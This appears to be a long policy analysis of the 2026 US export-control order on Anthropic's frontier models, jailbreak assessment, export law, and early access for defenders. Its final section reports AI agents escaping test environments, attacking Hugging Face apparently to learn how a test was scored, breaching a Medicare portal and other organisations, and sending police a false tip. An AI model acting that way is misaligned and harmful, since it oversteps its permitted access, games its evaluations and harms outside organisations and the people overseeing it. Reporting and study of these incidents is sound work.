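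Anthropic thought the government should consider how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. It objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The official's comment to Axios partly answers this objection, since less capable models would not be affected, but every future model at the level of Mythos could still be recalled. According to Anthropic's documentation, as cited by CNAS, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, before Fable 5 launched. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible.

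After the dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparisons are right. But such comparisons cover only what the researchers obtained, and a more persistent attacker might get further with the same technique. The first measure also becomes more lenient as the industry advances, since each developer can point to what its competitors' models already do.

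CNAS proposed similar measures but would have CAISI and the NSA carry them out. They would reproduce the jailbreak, try variations on it and test it on other companies' models before choosing a response, which could range from a repair to cutting off public access. Trying variations would address the main weakness in Anthropic's comparison, and a government assessment would not depend on a company with revenue at stake. Testing would take time, so officials would still have to decide whether to keep the model online in the meantime.

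The government eventually accepted imperfect safeguards. Anthropic's new classifier failed to block the reported technique in a small fraction of cases, though the company said the answers in those cases lacked the detail an attacker would need. On the day Lutnick withdrew the order, Anthropic also said it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

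## Whether export-control law reaches access to a hosted model

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order of 12 June before any court ruled on whether he had the power to issue it. Export-control law deals mainly with things that leave the country or pass to foreigners, and the weights of Claude Fable 5 did neither. Customers had only hosted access to the model. If answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model, the Commerce Department could restrict many other American AI services by letter. Otherwise, the order had little legal basis as applied to ordinary users.

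### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of commercial products that also have military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rules are the Export Administration Regulations. A company needs a licence only if the regulations cover the item, its planned activity counts as an export, and a rule requires a licence for that export.

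Items include physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The design of an advanced chip is technology, even if nobody ships a chip.

A company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States. The regulations also cover moving it from one foreign country to another, or passing it to someone else within a foreign country. A deemed export can involve only technology or source code, and its destination is the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the term covers a Canadian on a temporary work visa but not one with a green card.

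Many exports need no licence. When one is needed, it is usually because the item is on a published list, which gives each controlled item a classification number, or because of rules about particular users and uses. BIS can also require a licence by sending an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about selling some of its products to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), these letters typically deal with specific buyers and often precede broader public restrictions. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person in the world.

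An is-informed letter is not formally a ban, since the company can still apply for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that they needn't approve the letter itself. The letter to Anthropic had no end date and would have applied until another letter replaced it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

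### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software could plausibly qualify. It is less clear whether the department followed the right procedure. In a letter about the order on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process of agency consultation and public notice that the Act, as they read it, requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's remark about other departments doesn't explain how Commerce identified the two models as an emerging technology.

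The other ground was Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for any item the regulations cover if there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence bodies in certain countries will get it. This fits the department's stated fear fairly well, because a foreign intelligence service would want a tool that finds zero-days. Mayer Brown, which otherwise criticises the order, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

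The rule applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to restrict access for Canadians and Britons too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd and notes that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

The government could answer that a control limited to China would be easy to evade, because someone in Beijing might use an account opened in Toronto. This risk of diversion would justify checking foreign customers carefully, and perhaps requiring licences in places where resale is common. It is a much weaker reason to require a licence for every user in an allied country, or for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, without evidence that they were likely to pass anything on.

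Both provisions also apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers. Even if Lutnick was right about the danger, they covered the use of a hosted model only if that use counted as one of these.

### A foreign engineer in Ohio

Suppose a Canadian software engineer works in Columbus, Ohio, on a temporary visa. She uses her employer's account to ask Fable 5 why a program keeps crashing. Her question goes to a data centre in the United States, where the model runs and returns a few paragraphs of advice.

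Under the department's earlier reading of the law, nobody has exported anything, because the engineer has used a service, the weights haven't moved, and she has seen none of the model's source code. Anthropic therefore needs no licence and has no reason to ask about her nationality.

Under the reading that Lutnick's order depends on, Anthropic releases the model to a person whenever it lets them use it. If that person is a Canadian working in the United States without a green card, the release is a deemed export to Canada, and Anthropic needs a licence for it from the evening of 12 June. This applies whatever she asks, even if she only wants the model to shorten an email. Anthropic would not need a licence to give an American colleague the same access, or to give it to her if she got a green card.

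Checking who logs in wouldn't be enough to comply either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that foreign employees might use a restricted model indirectly. For example, the engineer's employer might have a tool that automatically sends her code to Fable 5 for checking.

| Situation | Earlier reading | Reading behind the June order |
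|---|---|---|
| The engineer in Ohio uses the hosted model | No export | Deemed export to Canada, licence needed |
| Her sister in Toronto uses it | No export | Export to Canada, licence needed |
| Her American colleague in Ohio uses it | No export | No export |
| A Canadian employee of Anthropic in California works directly with the weights | Probably a deemed export, but weights were not on the control list | Deemed export, licence needed |

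### The case against the order

Before June 2026, BIS had consistently held that using American software over the internet was not an export, as long as the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies had widely relied on and that were still on the bureau's website when the order came out.

The regulations on deemed exports support the same conclusion. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is access that no one has used. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

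The department would probably reply that a developer can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, did this to its models, so it would be awkward for the company to play down the risk. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access gives users some of the technology.

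BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. Object code is the translated version of a program that a computer runs, and people mostly can't read it, but a skilled engineer can slowly and with difficulty work back to the source code that programmers wrote. By the same reasoning, an ordinary conversation with a model shouldn't count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible. The comparison is less convincing for a customer who sends millions of questions in order to copy the model, but the Commerce Department could act against that customer without restricting everyone else.

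In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and Mayer Brown both see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and only one chamber had passed this one. Even if the bill became law, the Commerce Department would still have to show that the model was a controlled item.

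The government's last attempt to control AI models through export law was narrower. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and put model weights on the control list, but didn't control access to the models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. So by June 2026 Lutnick had no listed control on weights to enforce.

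Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Lutnick had required a licence to export the models, so if using a hosted model isn't an export, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving its foreign customers. But testing that argument would have risked the criminal penalties Lutnick had threatened.

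Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has already made widely available, and anyone could sign up to use Fable 5. But this conflicts with the argument that letting people use a model doesn't release it. Anthropic never published the weights, so if that argument is right, selling access to the public didn't make the model widely available either.

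### The best case for the government

Writing as an export lawyer, Loveless (2026) argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and intangible know-how as well as physical goods, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This argument explains why officials turned to export-control law, but it doesn't show that using a model is an export.

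Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found a better approach, treating the model's answers as the exported item. Technology includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote a working exploit for a user abroad, that information would clearly have left the country, wherever the weights were. Under this theory, the engineer in Ohio could still ask about her crashing program, but giving her controlled attack software might be a deemed export.

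The theory also explains why a jailbreak would matter to export officials, since the safeguards determine whether such answers reach foreign users. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning particular kinds of answer or identifying the controlled items they might help someone build. Nearly all answers would have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

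The department's position was strongest for foreign employees of Anthropic who worked directly with the weights, because letting them do so probably does release technology. But Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. When Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June, he gave up part of the control that was easiest to defend in law.

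Congress has let the deemed-export rule stand, so it also seems to have accepted BIS's power to define exports broadly. That could help BIS defend a new regulation that expressly covered hosted access. It is weaker support for a letter issued under the existing definition, which BIS had for years interpreted as excluding remote use. Based on the published arguments, the critics have the stronger case about ordinary users.

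### Other powers the government might use

BIS could publish a control on models with certain capabilities instead of writing to one company. Mayer Brown suggests using classification 0Y521, a holding category, once the bureau has worked out which technical features concern it. Developers would then know in advance whether a model was likely to be covered. But listing a model would only make it a controlled item, and BIS would still need authority over remote access before it could restrict people who only use the model.

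The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, covers many kinds of transactions with foreigners, not just exports. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, already restrict some cloud services. However, to protect the free flow of information, the Berman Amendment to the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

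Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign threats to American information technology, would also be a poor fit. It is meant to keep risky foreign technology out of the United States, and it requires officials to identify particular countries or persons as adversaries. A worldwide restriction on an American product would not keep foreign technology out or identify any adversary.

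The Defense Production Act also looks unpromising as a way to block a model's release. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it only to require reports. The Act is mainly used to get industry to supply what national defence needs, so using it to keep a product off the market would require a novel legal argument.

The government had already used a different power against Anthropic. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer could lose many customers through such measures, but they don't stop the public from using its models.

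Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that a California judge called the official record justifying the government's measures against Anthropic "slim" and found that its designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation. In a separate case, a divided appeals court panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The California ruling shows that a judge may examine the evidence behind a national-security claim, but it doesn't settle what export law covers.

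### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic didn't challenge the June order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and they lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic shut it down. Legion sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225).

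Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that a company can't recover lost ground in such a fast-moving market. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued in its complaint that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also invoked the protection for informational materials. According to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, it asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement in the meantime.

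The case could have tested the department's theory directly. Legion's developers were in Canada, so the judge might have had to decide whether Anthropic sends a model abroad when it answers a question from someone there. The deemed-export rule would have mattered less.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026), so the case ended without a ruling on the order's legality.

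HSF Kramer concluded that negotiating with the government may be faster than suing it. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks, which a lawsuit might not have achieved. But if every company settles, the courts will have few chances to rule on whether the department has this power.

### The department's position after June

Lutnick lifted the restrictions without conceding that he had lacked the authority to impose them. He still described the matter in export terms, saying in his 30 June statement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, including deemed exports.

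Kessler went further in his July testimony, explicitly linking the voluntary review to the export-control power. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward if it didn't volunteer. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order.

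He also expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but he described the June order as the current framework and doubted that more regulation would necessarily improve national security. According to Gizmodo, The Information had reported in June that officials had been considering wider controls on AI models based on export law. With a published rule, developers would at least know which models were covered, and opponents would have something clearer to challenge than a private letter to one company.

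Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did this to comply with the June order. If the company can identify users by nationality, it might be able to obey a similar order in future without also cutting off Americans.

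## Whether early access for defenders makes systems safer

Holding a model back gives defenders time, but systems become safer only if people use that time to repair them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, is the best test so far because the company has published how many flaws its models found and how many were patched. Early access seems to have worked well for companies that could repair their own code. It worked much less well for open-source software, where volunteers had received thousands of reports by November 2026 and fixed only a small share of them.

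### From a flaw to an installed fix

One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library used by billions of devices. When a device connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that proves its identity, and software like wolfSSL checks it. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates, so a fake bank site would look genuine. According to Anthropic, the model also built a working exploit.

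AI has sped up finding flaws more than any other step in fixing them. Someone then has to confirm that each flaw is real. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the model's findings, judge how serious they are and write reports. The reports go privately to the software's maintainers, who write, test and release a patch for users to install. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if it is finished sooner. Installation can be slow for a library like wolfSSL, which is built into other companies' products, because a device is protected only once its manufacturer has put the patch in an update and its owner has installed it.

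AI helps less with these later steps. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, but a bad patch can break a program or leave the flaw open, so people still check them. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Customers get the patch sooner but have to test it themselves.

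Attackers have also become faster. Help Net Security reported that Google found at least one hacking operation that no longer needs a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. Each day of delay in installing a patch is therefore more dangerous than it used to be.

Maintainers can't count on keeping a flaw secret while they fix it. The team behind OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, has seen AI tools find several flaws that another researcher then found independently. It now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The following week's edition (2026) reported that two serious flaws, in the programming languages PHP and Java, leaked before their planned publication dates and forced maintainers to rush out fixes.

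### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Mozilla had the clearest success. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla ran the model on the new version before releasing it, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), so the fixes could reach users with an ordinary browser update. Mozilla also controls the code and employs people who can fix it.

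Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Altogether, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks.

Anthropic didn't say how many of those 10,000 the partners had fixed. A total would not have helped anyone break into a system, though the risk of helping attackers is a sound reason to keep individual flaws secret. The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, that almost nothing had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it.

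More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records what the dashboard showed in May.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
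| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people doing this work were overloaded. By November, the 90-day window had passed for the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them in more than five months. Some of the reports were mistaken or duplicates, so the real backlog is smaller than the totals suggest, though still large.

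Checking the model's findings is slow too. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. They confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, though this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for all the findings. This gets the reports out faster but leaves volunteers to find the false alarms. Some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down.

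Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analysed 34 of them by 6 November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had also patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity couldn't reconcile Anthropic's totals with its itemised public record, which by November listed only 217 fixes. Even the higher figure of 629 fixes is a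 small share of the reports.

Patching went much faster at companies using Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product that scans a customer's own code. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to these companies fixing their own software rather than depending on volunteers. They were also using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, so defenders could evidently do a lot of repair work without early access to a restricted model.

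### More patches than users can install

Hackaday reported that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in its November update, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, bringing its total for the year to more than 5,100. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. NIST, which adds technical details to the public catalogue of flaws, could no longer keep up and now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to use or that affect government and other critical software.

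An organisation usually has to test an update before installing it on important machines, so it can't install thousands at once and has to guess which ones matter. Of roughly 95,000 flaws added to the public catalogue in 2026, only about 200 had reached CISA's list of flaws known to be used in attacks. Most of the others will probably never be used, so a large number of fixes may prevent only a few attacks.

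But the list can only include attacks that someone has noticed. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix came out, according to Help Net Security. When attackers began using a newly disclosed OpenSSH flaw in November, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it.

### The federal clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the June order set up a clearinghouse to help with the flood of reports. Its members are the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director, the secretaries of defence and homeland security, and the heads of the NSA and CISA. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026), the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning so that organisations don't all search the same code, to confirm the flaws they find, and to decide which fixes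 and patches should come first.

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no figures. CISA and the Treasury later launched software that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates before they enter CISA's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Removing duplicates should be useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of the company's totals fell in November because many of its reports turned out to describe the same flaws.

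Gold Eagle can't make anyone fix vulnerabilities, though. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the administration had not said what help overstretched maintainers would get. It quotes Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the Fable 5 jailbreak: "The bottleneck was never knowing about more bugs." Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

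The clearinghouse also creates a risk, because a central list of unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, and the administration had not explained how it would protect the data. The NSA, a member, also looks for weaknesses in foreign networks, so it could use unpatched flaws itself. No published figures show how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix.

### How long the head start lasts

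Defenders' head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model without effective safeguards. Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long that takes, because anyone who has one can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months overall. UK AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that this gap was six to ten months in 2025.

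If that gap held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic expected slightly more time, predicting in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Both are estimates, and UK AISI's figure for long simulated attacks is based on only a handful of networks. But the dashboard's November count, almost seven months after the announcement and at the end of the August-to-November range, shows that maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them.

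Defenders' head start ends sooner against some attackers than others. A well-funded spy agency might steal a model or build its own before an open-weight version appears. A petty criminal might have to wait longer, because some open-weight models need expensive equipment. Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 specialised processors. Once someone has access, an open-weight model can be cheap to use. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

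### When withholding helps and when it hurts

Commey's mathematical model of this problem has three groups of people. Sophisticated attackers, such as spy agencies, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its AI model. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't, and use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some of them also find substitutes.

The model compares four policies:

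- keeping access controlled indefinitely
- giving selected defenders the AI model first and releasing it publicly later
- publishing the weights at once with safeguards
- publishing the weights at once with minimal restrictions

Each policy gets a score that adds up the benefits of access over time and subtracts the harm from attacks, giving more weight to the near future. The score also subtracts a one-off penalty for irreversible losses, such as those from weights that can't be recalled. Harm grows with opportunistic misuse, and it grows disproportionately with the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do.

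Sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a withheld AI model at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D, so their average waiting times are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D. If λ_S is larger, withholding the model gives attackers more time with this kind of tool than defenders get. In Commey's baseline, λ_S is 0.95 a year and λ_D is 0.70, so after one year a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. If the tool is equally useful to both, releasing it would then add more to what defenders can do than to what attackers can do.

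Even if sophisticated attackers already have substitutes for a model, that alone doesn't justify releasing it. Opportunistic attackers have almost none, so a release gives them nearly all of the new ability. Delay helps most when there are many opportunistic attackers, sophisticated ones are slow to find substitutes, and the defenders with early access work quickly. It does harm when sophisticated attackers already have an equivalent and the delay mainly keeps the tool from other defenders.

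Commey also calculates the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders put protection in place at a rate μ and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The first part of the formula is the chance that the defender beats the attacker with no time limit. The second part lowers that chance to account for the end of the early-access period. In the table, the first two rows use Commey's baseline rates, and the second row applies them to the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5. The last row is Commey's example of a head start that is nominally long but almost useless.

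| Average time for defenders to put protection in place | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | Early-access period | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 21 months | 72% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 9 weeks | 33% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |

With the baseline values, giving defenders early access scored best, slightly ahead of publishing the weights with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges of values for illustration. Controlled access came first in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones.

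The scores also can't show whether Anthropic was right to wait, because in this model a public release means publishing the weights, and Fable 5 was a hosted service. The formula is more useful because it shows that the length of a delay matters less than how fast defenders work during it. Mozilla's results suggest that μ is high for a company that controls its own code and updates, while the open-source figures suggest that it is much lower for volunteers. A developer that wants a short delay to be worthwhile should therefore choose partners who can fix widely used software quickly, and pay for help where they can't.

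### Weak cryptography takes longer to replace

On 2 December 2026, ONCD, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about what frontier models can do in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and other data secret. American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers (2026). The agencies assessed these with the companies and concluded that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. But they expect criminals and hostile states to get similar abilities, and they urged industry and government to upgrade their systems faster.

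A head start of a few months helps defenders less with a weakness in a cryptographic method than with an ordinary bug. A patch to one program can fix an ordinary bug, but a cryptographic weakness affects every product that uses the method, and two computers can switch to a new method only if both support it. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once the method is broken.

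The agencies didn't name the affected cryptography or set a timetable, so organisations can't tell from the statement which systems to upgrade first. The statement builds on Executive Order 14412 of June 2026, which aims to speed up the move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Outsiders can't judge whether that cryptography would also withstand the new AI methods, because they don't know what the companies found.

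### Organisations left out of early access

Early access favours large organisations. Developers and officials are unlikely to choose a small hospital or a local water company as a partner, and such organisations have fewer ways to get a substitute than a spy agency does. In June the export-control order cut off defenders in allied countries as well. Commey adds that people who maintain a system often know things about it that a central team doesn't, so leaving them out loses some of the best defenders.

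Even when defenders have access to a public model, its safeguards can block their work. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in to its systems, it first tried hosted commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack code. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines.

Anthropic replies that small organisations benefit when its partners fix software that everyone uses. It estimated in June that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It said the 150 organisations it added that month included more from power, water and healthcare. It also argued that it couldn't open the model to everyone until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

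The reply is convincing for something like a browser. A small hospital that uses Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes without using Mythos Preview, and it probably has nobody who could use the model to search Firefox's code. The reply is less convincing for old equipment that no longer gets updates, software written for one customer, or a badly configured network, because no partner is likely to look for those problems. A small organisation may also take longer to install the partners' patches, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

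The June order tries to help such organisations. It calls for making security tools easier for them to get, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Money for staff may help more than access to a model. The Atlantic Council reports that in March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies to help open-source maintainers sort and fix the flaws reported to them.

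## Government responses to models that broke into real systems

Delaying a model's release cannot prevent harm the model causes before then. In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests or training. Nobody had told the models to do this, and some were not yet available to the public. The disclosures led to a parliamentary inquiry in Australia. In the United States, they added to a consumer-protection investigation and preceded a voluntary accord and a new task force.

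### The intrusions

In mid-July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored. In September, Sam Altman said the attack was still the most serious unexpected behaviour OpenAI had seen (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

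At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Other incidents that did not involve break-ins came to light in the autumn. Anthropic agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, and one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

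The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of test and training runs.

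OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips, and the agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message. The Prime Minister's office found out nine days after OpenAI sent it.

### Why a review before release misses them

The June order's review starts no earlier than 30 days before a company gives a model to trusted partners. A model in training may be months away from that point, and a company may never release an experimental model.

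An agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the Medicare portal five days before Altman told staff about the limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI didn't discover the breach until August, so it couldn't have warned the officials who were deciding which customers should get GPT-5.6.

A model can also be more dangerous inside the company than after its release. The agent in the Medicare case lacked the safeguards that OpenAI usually puts on its public models. Delaying the model's public release by another month would not have protected Services Australia, and more testing might have created new risks, as it did at UK AISI in July.

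To limit the damage, governments would need to know quickly when an internal agent escapes. The United States had no general requirement to report such incidents in October, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that companies often disclosed them weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

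### The Australian inquiry

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company had delayed telling the government because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

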